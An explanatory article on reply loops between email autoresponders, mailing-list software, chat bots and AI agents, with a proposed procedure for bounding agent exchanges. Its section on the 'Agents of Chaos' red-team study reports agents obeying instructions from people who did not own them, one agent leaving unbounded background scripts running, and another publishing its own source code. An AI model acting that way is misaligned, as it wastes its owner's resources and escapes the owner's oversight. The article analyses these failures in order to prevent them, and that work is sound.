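The List- fields were originally created for other purposes. Neufeld and Baer (1998), in *The Use of URLs as Meta-Syntax for Core Mail List Commands*, defined List-Post and five others so that mail programs could offer buttons for posting, unsubscribing or getting help. Chandhok and Wenger (2001), in *List-Id*, added a permanent name for the list, because its posting address may change when it moves to another server. Both standards reserve the fields for list software, so finding one is good evidence that the message didn't come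 straight from a person, but lists don't have to include them.

### What a list can do

A mailing list's first defence against automatic replies is its return path. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Mailing Lists and Aliases* reproduces the rule from RFC 1123, an internet standard: a list MUST replace the sender's return path with the address of a person who administers the list, and MUST leave the From line alone. The rule is meant to spare authors annoying bounces from a membership they can't correct, but it also diverts vacation notices. A responder that ignores the other checks but still replies to the return path sends its notice to the list's manager, so no subscriber sees it.

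Some notices arrive at the posting address anyway, and the list can filter out the labelled ones. In Mailman, a widely used list manager, an administrator can match any header line against a pattern, according to GNU Mailman's *Configuring Mailman*. These settings would discard correctly labelled replies:

```
header_checks:
  Auto-Submitted: auto-replied
jump_chain: discard
```

The pattern leaves out "auto-generated" because some lists exist to distribute mail from programs, such as reports of changes to software. Without the last line, Mailman holds matching messages for a moderator and may notify the sender. The GNU Mailman bug report *Infinite loops with Auto-Reply* describes someone who came back from vacation to 3,500 messages saying that her post was waiting for approval. Mailman had kept her automatic replies from the other subscribers by holding them, but it sent her a notice for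 each one, and her responder replied to the notices.

A mailing list's software is also a responder when it sends automatic messages or answers commands. By default, Mailman sends at most 10 of these a day to any one address. GNU Mailman calls the limit a "fallback safety valve" because the program already declines to answer mail with a Precedence value of "bulk", "junk" or "list".

The fallback is useful because those checks are incomplete. GNU Mailman's *Automatic response handler* describes checks for Precedence and X-Ack, a field senders can use to decline an acknowledgement, but not for Auto-Submitted. A notice that fully follows Moore's standard could therefore still get an automatic reply.

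The limit also stops loops in which a responder sends more than one reply to each message. The discussion in which Von Rospach described his three-month loop began with a copy of Outlook that answered each message from Mailman's command address twice. Mailman answered both replies with error messages, and Outlook sent four more notices. With a limit of 10, Mailman would have sent 1, 2 and 4 answers in the first three rounds, then 3 in the fourth, and stopped. The drawback is that a person who sends many commands also has to wait until the next day. *Mailing list commands being limited?* quotes the notice Mailman sends such people, which gives avoiding loops between "email robots" as the reason for the limit.

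A list can cap the number of posts it accepts each day to limit loops from unlabelled notices sent to its posting address. LISTSERV, another list manager, accepts 50 posts a day by default and then holds the list until its owner or the server's administrator releases it, according to L-Soft's *Daily-Threshold=*. In the example above, if there were no other posts that day, the cap would take effect early in the fifth round. The list would have made 100,000 deliveries instead of 6.1 million.

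A lively discussion can also reach 50 posts, and the hold then blocks everyone. Von Rospach thought such mistakes were worse than the occasional loop, calling false positives "VERY bad things on a list". LISTSERV list owners can instead set a daily limit for each subscriber, which is off by default. A limit of 5 would restrict the three responders to 15 posts a day in total and leave the list open to everyone else. But LISTSERV notifies the sender when it refuses a post, and a poorly designed responder may reply to that notice.

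Lists also need protection from bounces that go to the posting address by mistake. LISTSERV looks for a From, Sender or Reply-To line in the body of a message that points back to the list, which suggests that the message is a bounce containing the original post. The check also rejects messages from people who quote a post with its header. L-Soft won't relax the check and advises list owners to teach subscribers to trim their quotations.

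### Which side can protect itself

A careful responder never adds to a loop, whatever the list does, but it can't keep a loop's notices out of its owner's mailbox. If Ana subscribes to the gardening list, she gets all 3,069 notices even though her own program sent none of them.

A mailing list can give its subscribers only rough protection from careless responders. *Stopping Mail Loops*, in the ezmlm-idx manual, explains that a misconfigured responder creates a completely new message, so the list can't tell it from a post. The manual's remedy is to unsubscribe the responder's address. Until somebody does that, a cap on posts is the only protection that doesn't depend on how the responder labels its mail.

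A list can do even less about automatic replies that go straight to the author of each post. Herrin (2022), in *Autoresponses from NANOG subscribers*, asked the managers of a network operators' list to stop Facebook's operations centre from replying to him whenever he posted. Those replies never passed through the list, so no filter there could catch them. GNU Mailman's *What can I do about users with broken autoresponders?* notes that a manager may not learn of the problem until an author complains. It recommends sending a polite note to the postmaster at the responder's site, then disabling the subscription if nothing changes.

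### Two lists that subscribe to each other

If the gardening list and an allotment list subscribe to each other, a post to either can circulate forever, even without an automatic responder. A list can reliably stop this kind of loop because the same message comes back. Older versions of Mailman use the X-BeenThere header line, which works much like Delivered-To. Each list adds an X-BeenThere line with its own address to the posts it sends out, and ignores any post that already has that line.

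This doesn't stop vacation notices. Sapiro (2011), in *Question about "Reply to All"*, explains that mail programs generally don't copy the line into replies, and that nobody could reply to a list post if they did.

Mailman 3 looks for the list's address in List-Post instead, according to GNU Mailman's *Posting loops*. This mark is weaker in one respect, because Neufeld and Baer allow only one List-Post line per message and let a sublist replace its parent's line with its own. If the allotment list did so, the gardening list's address would be gone when the post came back, and the gardening list would accept the post again.

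The check has missed recirculated mail. In October 2024, an outside system was sending old posts back to the Postfix users' mailing list, and Mailman's log of its checks, reproduced in *mm3* (2024), shows that the loop rule didn't match. The person handling the problem held the messages based on the sending system's network address.

Scott (2004), in *lists that are members of each other*, wanted to make two lists members of each other and hoped that the X-BeenThere header would prevent a loop. He then looked for a method that would work even if the header was lost in transit. A respondent in *how to arrange a list with 'affiliate' members* warned that anything able to remove X-BeenThere could remove any other tag, and suggested using the message ID, which almost every message keeps.

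According to Newcastle University's *Mail loop detection*, Sympa, a list manager used at the university, adds an X-Loop line with the list's name to messages and refuses to send two messages with the same ID to one list. If a subscriber forwards a post back to the list, Sympa drops it without explanation because the X-Loop line is still there. The university advises against subscribing two lists to each other and recommends Sympa's own arrangement for including one list in another. That arrangement is safer, especially since software such as ezmlm-idx removes most Received lines, which makes the hop limit a less reliable last resort.

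### Sending replies to the whole list

Many list managers can add a Reply-To line with the list's address, so that an ordinary reply goes to everyone. The argument for this setting is that it keeps discussion on the list even if subscribers forget to choose "reply all", and makes the archive more complete.

The main argument here against pointing Reply-To at the list is that a responder that wrongly follows Reply-To will post its notice to the list. When the owner of a programming list proposed this setting in 1994, one subscriber voted against it because of vacation programs. Penev (1994), in *Replies go to the list*, answered that the list took every care to identify loops, but admitted to being new to running lists and promised to ask about the software.

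Later experience supports the objection, though not conclusively. Williams, in *loops with "out of office/vacation" autoresponders*, reported massive loops on lists at an institution where many people used GroupWise, an office mail system. He asked why those lists had such trouble when replies went to all members, since he had never seen a loop on another list he managed. The GroupWise responders may have contributed to the loops as much as the reply setting did.

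*Vacation email loop* (Merlin, 2001) estimates that turning the setting off would prevent many such loops but not all, since some responders reply to the list's address regardless. A list that hides its authors is also vulnerable, because its own address appears in the From line. *Looping problem* (Snider, 2001) reports that after Snider started such a list, one subscriber's vacation notice looped up to 600 times overnight.

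The convenience may be worth the risk for a small discussion list with a filter and a cap on posts. The setting should be off for a list of 2,000 people, which is likely to include several absent subscribers at any time.

### Storms of "reply all"

A long Cc line can act as a mailing list without any of a list's defences. In October 2023, a company sent a request to every address it could find for the networks connected to an internet exchange in Dublin. Almost nine hours later, Lewis (2023) complained in *Autoresponders gone wild* that support systems were still answering each other. One of them was emailing all the recipients several times a minute. The rule about named recipients couldn't prevent this, because the Cc line named everybody. A second system, at Meta, replied to only one address, which spared the other recipients but probably kept the first system replying.

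People can produce similar floods by themselves, in what is called a reply-all storm. Someone writes to a large group by mistake, a few recipients reply to everyone to ask why they got the message, and others reply to everyone to demand that they stop. No label can stop the storm, because Moore reserves Auto-Submitted for mail from programs and these messages come from people. Suppression windows don't help either, since people don't use them and most write only once or twice. The storm ends when people lose interest, although each message may also set off any careless automatic responders in the group.

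The sender can prevent a storm by putting the recipients in Bcc, so that "reply all" reaches only the sender. One participant in *Mail Loop From Hell*, an online discussion, explained Bcc to everyone during a storm in a message sent by Bcc, and the replies stayed off the list. Another objected that the filters people use to sort list mail also miss such a message. The owner of a mailing list can require approval for every post, or rely on a limit such as LISTSERV's, which counts posts from both people and programs.

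## Keeping chat bots from answering each other

Chat bots can trigger replies from each other just as vacation programs do, and usually faster, because chat servers deliver messages immediately. Moore limited his standard to internet email and wrote that he had not considered its use in instant messaging. Chat systems have their own rules, some older than his.

### Messages that programs must not answer

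IRC, a chat system that dates from 1988, has two commands for sending text. PRIVMSG sends an ordinary message, and NOTICE sends one that programs must leave unanswered:

```
PRIVMSG ben :Are you coming on Monday?
NOTICE ana :I am away until the 20th.
```

To prevent loops, RFC 1459, the 1993 IRC specification by Oikarinen and Reed, prohibits automatic replies to a NOTICE. Servers must not send back an error message either, even if they can't deliver the NOTICE. Email uses two separate conventions for this, the Auto-Submitted label and the null return path.

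Matrix, an open chat protocol, has a similar message type called m.notice. Under the Matrix specification, apps should display notices differently from ordinary text, and bots must never respond to them.

Both rules are stricter than Moore's SHOULD NOT, but they still let programs write to each other when they need to. Suppose Ana's bot needs a train time from a timetable bot. It asks in an ordinary message, the timetable bot answers with a notice, and the exchange ends there. If the timetable bot answers with an ordinary message instead, Ana's bot may thank it, and the protocol doesn't stop the two from continuing to reply to each other. As with Auto-Submitted, the sending program has to choose the right type and the receiving program has to respect it.

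### Marks added by the platform

Developers register their bots with Discord and Slack, and the platform marks whatever those bots post, so the sender doesn't have to label each message. The mark is "author.bot" on Discord and "bot_id" on Slack, according to *Bot loop protection*, part of the documentation for OpenClaw, a program that connects AI agents to chat accounts.

What happens next is up to the programmer of the receiving bot. The usual convention has two checks:

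```
if this bot wrote the message: ignore it
if the message is marked as coming from a bot: ignore it
otherwise: answer it
```

The first check is necessary because the platform may send a bot a copy of its own post. Without it, a bot that answers everything in a channel would answer itself, as Carson's vacation program did on SunSpots. The second check prevents loops between different bots. A bot with only the first check works until another bot joins the channel. With three such bots, the messages would double every round, as they did with the three careless responders on Dora's gardening list.

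### Telegram's ban

For years Telegram prevented bots from receiving each other's messages, whatever settings their developers chose. Telegram's *Bots FAQ*, as it stood in January 2026, explained that bots talking to each other "could potentially get stuck in unwelcome loops".

Telegram could enforce this because it knows which accounts are bots. Developers register each bot through Telegram's BotFather tool, and every message passes through Telegram's servers. Email has no central operator, so recipients depend on senders to label automatic messages.

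| System | Who marks an automatic message | Who stops the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Email, IRC, Matrix | the sending program | the receiving program |
| Discord, Slack | the platform | the receiving program |
| Telegram before May 2026 | the platform | the platform |

Each row of the table relies on one fewer program to behave correctly than the row above it. In the last row, a bot can't join a loop even if its programmer didn't know loops could happen.

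But the protection covers only what the platform recognises as a bot, and some agents work through a person's account. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, the program has no bot user of its own on WhatsApp and answers from its owner's account, so its messages look like the owner's. On Matrix, OpenClaw can recognise only the bot accounts listed in its settings.

### How Telegram relaxed the ban

On 7 May 2026, Telegram's *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles* announced that bots could now respond to other bots. Bots still don't generally receive each other's messages. A developer has to turn on a setting called Bot-to-Bot Communication Mode, and the conditions depend on the kind of chat, as Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication* sets out:

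- **Groups:** A bot receives another bot's message if it is a command addressed to that bot or a direct reply to one of its posts. At least one of the two must have the mode on. A bot that has the mode on receives all messages from other bots if it is also an administrator of the group or has permission to read everything there.
- **Private chats:** Both bots must have the mode on. Otherwise the sender gets an error.
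- **Business accounts:** A bot connected to a business account can write to other bots in that account's chats. Only the sending bot needs the mode.

In groups, a bot can receive another bot's messages even if its own developer never changed a setting. Suppose Ben wrote a bot in 2020 that answers every reply to its posts, assuming that only people could reply. If Ana's bot has the mode on and replies to Ben's bot, Ben's bot receives the message. If both bots post their answers as direct replies, each answer meets the condition for the next delivery, and the loop can continue. Requiring both developers to opt in, as in private chats, would have prevented this.

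Telegram now requires developers who use the mode to make sure that exchanges end. It recommends ignoring repeated messages, limiting each bot to perhaps one reply every few seconds, and setting a maximum depth or a timeout, both overall and for each pair of bots. A bot must also remain stable if another bot deliberately keeps answering instantly. Telegram may restrict developers who handle loops badly.

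Of these safeguards, only the maximum depth or a timeout on the whole exchange is certain to end a loop, and Telegram doesn't suggest a figure for either. Ignoring repeats works against bots with a fixed text, but an AI agent can phrase the same empty reply differently every time. A rate limit ends a fast loop if the bot discards the messages that exceed it. If the bot saves them and answers later, the gain is still 1 and the loop only slows down. Two bots that each reply every five seconds exchange 34,560 messages a day, which is within Telegram's own cap. The January FAQ gave that cap as 20 messages a minute from each bot in a group, or 57,600 a day for two bots.

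The May update also lets any user connect a bot to their profile to answer messages on their behalf. If Ana and Ben both do this, their bots could answer each other in a loop, as their vacation replies did. Each bot would receive messages from a person's account, so a check for bot accounts might not catch the loop. A connected bot can reply only in private chats that had an incoming message in the last 24 hours, but each new message in a loop would restart that period. Owners can exclude chats with their contacts, which would keep friends' bots from answering each other.

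### What OpenClaw does by default

OpenClaw's first safeguard is to limit when its agent replies. In a group chat, the agent by default answers only approved senders, and only when they mention it. OpenClaw keeps other messages as context for the agent to read when somebody does address it. Hermes Agent, a similar program, also waits for a mention in Discord's server channels but answers every direct message, according to Nous Research's *Discord Setup*.

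The mention rule stops a simple loop. If Ana asks her agent a question and it posts an answer, Ben's agent stays quiet because the answer doesn't mention it. But there are several ways around the rule:

- On Discord, Slack, Telegram, WhatsApp and some other services, a reply to an agent's post counts as a mention. Two agents that use the reply function can therefore keep triggering each other.
- OpenClaw can also search the text for an agent's name. If Ben's agent is called Otto, a remark such as "I agree with Otto" may be enough to wake it.
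- The rule has no effect where the program can't detect mentions, and users can turn it off for any group.
- An agent can write a mention itself.

*Discord 安全配置指南*, a Chinese guide to setting up a project based on OpenClaw, describes the last of these. Its bots "learned" to mention other bots and began repeating each other's answers. After somebody used "@everyone", which addresses the whole channel, the bots mentioned each other endlessly and made the channel unusable. The guide blames a combination of settings. This is an anecdote from one small project, but it shows why a rule about mentions isn't enough on its own when the programs compose their own text.

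OpenClaw has a separate setting for messages from other bots, "allowBots", which has three values on Discord. With "false", the agent ignores all bots, which prevents loops but also cooperation. With "true", it may respond to any bot's message, which the guide calls dangerous. The guide recommends "mentions", which makes the agent respond only to bots that mention it. A coordinating bot can then mention a specialist, and the specialist's answer ends the exchange unless it mentions the coordinator.

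OpenClaw's defaults have become more permissive. In July 2026, OpenClaw described accepting messages from bots as an option users could enable. By late November, its agents accepted them by default on Discord, Slack and Mattermost, subject to the usual rules on mentions and approved senders. OpenClaw has no separate setting for bots on Telegram, where they must pass the same checks as people.

When bots can trigger an agent, OpenClaw limits how fast any two bots can exchange messages. The default is 20 messages in 60 seconds across both directions. If a pair exceeds this, OpenClaw ignores their messages to each other for the next 60 seconds. As with a suppression window, this normally ends the loop permanently.

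The July documentation said that this guard prevents two bots from replying to each other indefinitely. The November version says that slower exchanges can continue. One message every three seconds stays within the limit and adds up to 28,800 a day. Many AI agents take longer than that to compose a reply, so a loop between them would never trigger the guard. OpenClaw also can't count messages that a Telegram bot posts in the name of a channel, because they don't identify a bot as the author.

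### Counting turns inside one program

OpenClaw has firmer limits when it runs both agents itself. One agent can message another, and after the answer the two may take turns replying. In an early 2026 version of OpenClaw's documentation, users could set the maximum from 0 to 5 turns, with a default of 5. By June, OpenClaw's *Session tools* gave a range of 0 to 20, with the same default. In both versions, an agent can stop sooner by answering "REPLY_SKIP".

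This does what Palme wanted his counter to do in email. His counter failed if either program dropped the number, but here the program that carries the agents' messages keeps the count, so the agents don't have to pass it on. That program also tells the receiving agent that the message didn't come from a user, so that the agent doesn't treat it as an instruction from its owner.

A third limit applies when several agents on one installation respond to the same message in a group. They get at most 4 rounds and 32 turns in total, enough for eight agents to speak once in every round. The discussion also ends if they all pass.

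| OpenClaw's limit | Default | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between two bots in a chat | 20 in 60 seconds, then 60 seconds of silence | exchanges with three seconds or more between messages |
| Turns between two agents it runs | 5 | a new exchange, if an agent starts one |
| Discussion in a group of agents it runs | 4 rounds and 32 turns | several messages within one turn |

According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, agents on the same installation can message each other by default. Users can turn this off or list the agents that may take part. Deleting the only agent left on the list lifts the restriction, because OpenClaw also removes that agent from the list, and an empty list lets all remaining agents message each other.

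### Silence or limited conversation

The best argument for keeping bots silent towards each other is that it protects people who haven't thought about loops. Most chat bots are built to answer people and work nearly as well without messages from other bots. Under Telegram's old ban, nobody had to decide how many replies were too many. Mistakes also did little harm, because users noticed when two bots failed to cooperate and could pass the message on themselves, whereas a loop can run all night in a channel that nobody is reading.

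The argument for letting bots converse is that some of their exchanges are useful. In Telegram's example, one bot asks another to review some code and then acts on the comments, in a group where people can supervise. Other examples are a coordinator that hands parts of an order to bots for translation and scheduling, and a business's bot that books a table through another bot. Under the ban, somebody had to copy messages between the bots, or a developer had to connect them outside Telegram. Bots connected that way can also loop, and nobody in the group sees it. A limit of five turns ends a useless exchange after a few messages. If it cuts off a useful one, a person can tell the bots to continue.

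The choice between a ban and limits depends partly on how often bots need to communicate with each other, which is probably more often for AI agents than for the simple bots Telegram had in mind. It also depends on who enforces the rule. A ban works without developers' help, but Telegram's new arrangement has the same weakness as the email conventions, because it relies on each developer to build a working limit.

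Bots that answer other bots only when addressed keep most of the benefits of both silence and conversation. Letting an agent read other messages without answering them, as OpenClaw does, also helps because the agent can use another bot's post the next time a person asks it something. Exchanges between bots still need a maximum number of turns. Telegram could enforce a limit but currently leaves it to developers.

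## What has happened when AI agents answered each other

In February 2026, a group of researchers, many of them at Northeastern University, gave six AI agents email accounts and access to Discord, then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Among other things, they tried to start a loop. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the results in more detail than is available for any other incident below.

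### How the agents worked

The agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine. Four, including two called Ash and Flux, used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and the other two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who configured it, but any of the twenty participating researchers could write to it. The agents could run commands on their machines and rewrite their own instruction files.

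A vacation program acts only when a message arrives, while an OpenClaw agent can also act on a schedule. By default, OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. The agent can also create cron jobs, tasks that the computer runs at set times. In practice, the agents rarely set up cron jobs unless their owners told them to, and they usually asked people for instructions when they could have carried on alone.

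The study can't show how common loops are among ordinary installations. The researchers wanted to find out what could go wrong rather than measure how often it did, so a single example was enough. They also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which warns that its agents aren't meant to serve several users and that untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to them.

### Answering the same email again

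The researchers told one agent to "check your email and respond when appropriate". It kept replying to messages it had already answered.

This fault can occur without a second responder. Ana's vacation program handles each message once, when the server delivers it, but the agent reread the whole mailbox at every check and had no record of which messages it had dealt with. An agent that did this at each default wake-up would answer the same email 48 times a day. Shapira and colleagues don't say how many duplicates their agent sent, but the rate was probably much lower, because scheduled tasks often failed early in the study and people triggered many of the checks by hand.

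The researchers took several days to correct the instruction. They first asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread mail. That restriction stops an agent from answering the same email twice, but it wouldn't stop a reply loop, because each answer from another program arrives as a new, unread message.

### A false alarm

The loop experiments grew out of an exchange between two agents in which a person prompted them every few messages to write more. Their owner mistakenly thought the agents were answering each other endlessly, panicked, and shut down Flux. The person's involvement was discovered later.

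The owner needed to know the length of the unattended chain, the run of consecutive messages with no human author. In this case, the chains were only a few messages long. Somebody who only notices that two agents are posting a lot can't tell whether they are in a loop or a person is keeping the conversation going.

### Four attempts to start a loop

The researchers then tried four times, all through Discord, to produce a real loop. Each time, the person giving the instructions was not the agents' owner.

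1. The researcher asked Ash to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one such file, waited about three minutes, checking at longer and longer intervals, and reported that the files were stable.
2. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor the same file, so that every check would change what Ash was checking. Ash started two background scripts to do this and announced that the setup was complete. Neither script had a stopping condition.
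3. The researcher asked Ash to contact Flux and compare notes on their recent projects. They talked for about six minutes before Flux ended the conversation.
4. The researcher told both agents to answer whatever the other posted, giving their thoughts and a follow-up question. This exchange lasted about an hour.

In the second attempt, Ash created an endless loop outside the conversation by handing the job to two scripts that would run until somebody stopped them. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down. It then left its two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files. A limit on messages would not have caught the loop, because Ash had stopped sending messages.

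In the third attempt, Flux read its own Discord posts, saw its user ID on them, and concluded that a second copy of itself was writing. It began publishing its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash described the error accurately but didn't intervene.

Carson's vacation program made a similar mistake in 1989, when it answered its own notice on the SunSpots list. His program could only repeat the notice, while Flux published its code. Flux also had the information it needed to recognise its own posts, but the language model misinterpreted that information. The usual check for a bot's own messages would have kept the question from reaching the model.

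People usually cite the fourth attempt as the example of an agent loop. It shows that two agents will follow an instruction to keep answering each other, even when it comes from someone who doesn't own them. It is weak evidence on whether agents fall into loops by themselves, because the instruction required a reply to every message and so set the gain at 1. The third attempt is better evidence on that question because the agents were free to stop, and their exchange ended in six minutes.

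The researchers describe only one run of each attempt, and Ash and Flux had the same owner and the same underlying model. Agents belonging to strangers might behave differently. None of the four attempts used email. Ash and Flux had both written to the mailbox of another agent, Jarvis, but the researchers mention no loop in their description of that mailbox.

### One hour or nine days

According to the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the agents in the fourth attempt exchanged messages for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) and stopped only when their owner intervened. The later web version gives no token count and describes an exchange of about an hour on 8 February, after which the agents themselves shut down the cron jobs behind it.

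The shorter figure is more credible. According to the project's summary page, also called *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), the team built the website with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had it compare each case study with the agents' logs. The correction probably came from that comparison, although the team doesn't say so there.

The token count also fits an hour better than nine days. Over nine days, 60,000 tokens would average fewer than 300 an hour, or about two paragraphs from the two agents combined.

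The original figure of nine days may have come from a cron job that Flux set up during the exchange to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. The summary page gives 17 February as the end of the study, exactly nine days after the exchange began. Somebody who assumed that the conversation lasted as long as the job was in place would have arrived at that figure.

The corrected account still leaves some doubt about why the agents stopped. Cron jobs frequently failed until an OpenClaw upgrade, which the paper dates to 10 February and the summary page to 8 February. If the paper's date is right, the scheduler was unreliable during the agents' conversation, which might have lasted longer with a working one.

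### The offsite

The journalist Evan Ratliff saw a loop that nobody had asked for among the AI agents at HurumoAI, a company he founded. He told Scientific American that all its co-founders and employees except him were AI agents. They talked in Slack, and he had set them up so that any incoming message would trigger them.

One day Ratliff asked the agents how their weekends had been. They described hikes they claimed to have taken, and he joked that this sounded like a company offsite in the making. According to Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues*, they posted 150 messages over the next two hours, polling each other on dates, discussing venues and debating how hard the various hikes were. Futurism reports that the discussion used up $30 of credits Ratliff had bought to run the agents.

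This is one person's account of an unusual company, but it is first-hand and the cause is clear. The agents also seem not to have answered every message. If just three of them had replied to every message from the others, as the careless responders did on Dora's gardening list, they would have passed 150 messages in the sixth round. With each reply sent within a minute or so, that would have taken several minutes, not two hours. Either the agents often didn't reply, or the software limited their replies.

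### The $47,000 loop

An account of a much more expensive incident has circulated since late 2025. In the usual version, two agents talked to each other for eleven days before anyone noticed, at a cost of $47,000.

Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story to a Medium post, which the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. Goryachev (2026), in *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days*, calls it a "real documented incident", but his source is the Tech Startups article, which reported an account by Teja Kusireddy. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the incident to GetOnStack. The company was developing a product to prevent such failures, and ZenML warns that its account is promotional.

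The details are inconsistent. ZenML gives the costs for four successive weeks as $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which total $25,658, a little over half the headline figure. An eleven-day loop also couldn't have caused the costs in all four weeks.

The versions also disagree about what the agents were doing. ZenML describes a service that helped users research market data and had been running for weeks, in which one agent asked for help and the other asked for clarification. Goryachev describes a single task that should have taken an afternoon, in which the loop was between an agent that analysed and one that verified. Neither includes an invoice or any of the messages.

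The story is plausible, since two agents could get stuck asking each other for clarification and a team without a spending alert might well miss it. But it comes only from people with something to sell, so the $47,000 is not a reliable estimate of what a loop costs.

Goryachev supports the story with research by Cemri and colleagues, who examined 1,600 records of agents working in groups and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. Those rates cover every kind of failure, including misunderstandings and poor results. Shapira and colleagues cite the same research for the narrower finding that circular exchanges occurred in systems built with seven frameworks.

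### Missing limits in published code

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for potential loops in source code instead of waiting for them to happen. They collected 6,549 agent projects written in Python from the code-sharing site GitHub, leaving out tutorials and isolated examples. Their tool, IAL-Scan, analyses a project without running it, in four steps:

1. It maps the model calls, tool calls and handoffs between agents, including connections that a programming framework makes behind the scenes.
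2. It finds every path on this map that leads back to its starting point.
3. It keeps the paths that could repeatedly do something costly, such as calling a model, or make stored data grow.
4. It checks whether a firm limit, such as a maximum number of turns, covers the whole path.

IAL-Scan found 340 candidates, which a language model filtered down to 74. The researchers then read the code for these and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects, or about 0.7% of the total. The other six had a limit, but in a place where the tool couldn't recognise it.

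Of the 68 loops, the 14 most like a reply loop were chats among several agents with no effective limit on turns, spread over 13 projects. Most of the 68 were not conversations between agents. The largest groups were 17 cases in which a program retried a failed step without limit and 16 in which a model could keep calling tools.

One single-agent case still resembles an old mail loop. When the model in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA returns an empty answer, the program adds a message telling it to "Respond with a real output" and calls it again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Majordomo did much the same in Von Rospach's three-month loop, answering every unusable message with a complaint that prompted another.

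In a confirmed case, nothing in the code is certain to stop the loop, whether or not anyone has seen the loop run. In 26 of the 68 cases, the model's output decides when the program finishes, and most runs may end normally. Hou and colleagues count these cases as failures because the developer is relying on the model to stop.

The 0.7% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how many projects have the problem, either. IAL-Scan covers only Python and eight frameworks. Hou and colleagues also checked what two other methods had flagged in a subset of the projects, and found seven real cases that IAL-Scan had missed. They excluded exchanges in which agents keep talking without making progress if this can't be detected from the code alone.

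For email, the more important gap is that IAL-Scan examines one project at a time. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents each start when a message arrives, write one reply and shut down. Neither program contains a loop, and each has a strict limit of one reply per run, but they can still answer each other forever because each reply starts the other program again. A developer could fix everything IAL-Scan reports and still release an agent that gets into a loop with someone else's.

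### How agent loops differ from vacation loops

Ana's vacation program sends the same notice every time, so a server that compares messages has a fair chance of detecting a loop. The notice doesn't request a reply, and another program answers it only because that program answers every message. In the exchange between Ash and Flux, every message was supposed to contain new thoughts and a new question. The wording changed constantly, and each question gave the other agent a reason to reply.

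Agent loops can also be harder to recognise than a loop between two vacation notices, because the messages can look like useful work. Ash and Flux designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and saved it as a reusable set of instructions, and Ratliff's agents compared dates and venues for an offsite. Anyone who opened a single message would have seen nothing wrong unless they knew that nobody had asked for the protocol or that the offsite was a joke.

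Agents sometimes stop without a person telling them to, which is the most encouraging difference from Ana's and Ben's programs, which never do. Ash finished its first file check within minutes, Flux ended the conversation about its twin, and the two of them shut down their relay after an hour. Even a small chance that an agent will leave a message unanswered brings the gain below 1, so the chain eventually ends. These cases are far too few to estimate that chance, which probably varies with the model and the instructions.

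An agent also needs a way to stop replying. In another part of the study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher pressed Ash to leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who addressed it. It had no way to ignore a message, and each announcement was itself a reply. The other party was human, but two agents with the same limitation could exchange such announcements indefinitely. OpenClaw's "REPLY_SKIP" deals with this for agents on the same installation.

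Stopping the conversation may not be enough if the agents have started other processes during it. A vacation program leaves behind only messages and its list of past replies. Ash left two scripts running, and Flux created a job that would have checked for messages from Ash for as long as the machine was on. If such a job keeps running after the conversation ends, it can start a new chain without any incoming mail.

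Finally, an agent's owner pays for the model to read and write every message in a loop. The price can rise as the exchange goes on, because many agents reread the whole conversation before each reply. This expense can limit a loop, as postage would have limited Ana's program, but only if the money can run out. Ratliff had paid in advance, and his loop cost him $30. An owner who pays by monthly invoice may not learn of a loop until the bill arrives.

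## Detecting and stopping reply loops among AI agents

Suppose Ana gives an AI agent its own mailbox and lets it answer without asking her. If the agent accepts mail for a single address, classifies the contents and sends a reply that depends on the classification, it is a personal responder in Moore's terms, like a vacation program. It therefore SHOULD NOT answer any message that another program has labelled as automatic.

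Two agents that obey this rule can barely converse. If Ana approves a letter to Ben and Ben's agent answers it, the answer carries the "auto-replied" label, so Ana's agent must not reply. If Ana's agent starts the conversation by itself, its first message is already automatic, and Ben's agent shouldn't answer. The agents might count as service responders, since Moore's examples include a calendar service that takes appointment requests by mail, but the rule about labels covers every kind of responder.

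The rule suits an agent that only tells people Ana is busy. An agent arranging a meeting with Ben's agent needs to send a proposal, read the counter-proposal and confirm. The standard allows this, because a SHOULD NOT permits exceptions for good reason. Moore also expects some responders to invite answers from other responders, as long as they prevent loops. Such agents need a bounded exchange, in which they may answer each other's labelled mail up to a fixed number of messages.

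Some owners don't need even that, because their agents never send mail and so can't take part in a reply loop. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes letting three assistants, Meta Muse, ChatGPT Dots and Claude Duet, decide which emails deserve his attention. He rejects every reply they draft because he wants to know what goes out in his name. The procedure below is for agents that do send mail.

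| Step | Relation to mail practice |
|---|---|
| 1. Drop the agent's own messages | unchanged |
| 2. Record each message before answering it | adapted, to track messages as well as senders |
| 3. Refuse bounces and notices | unchanged for headers, new for the text |
| 4. Label everything the agent sends | adapted, to let agents recognise each other |
| 5. Carry a count of the unattended chain | new in practice, though Palme proposed a counter in 1997 |
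| 6. Cap replies per thread, per correspondent and overall | adapted from help-desk limits |
| 7. At a cap, send nothing and tell a person | adapted, since a vacation program tells nobody |

### Before the model reads a message

An agent can receive its own mail even without a mailing list. Nylas notifies a program of new messages in its mailbox, and it sends the same notification when the agent sends a message, so an agent that answered every notification would answer itself. Nylas's sample code begins by comparing the sender's address with the agent's. If a person also writes from that mailbox, the code can't use the address to tell that person's mail from the agent's, and has to check the message ID against a list of messages the agent sent. Nylas recommends a separate mailbox for each agent, which avoids this problem.

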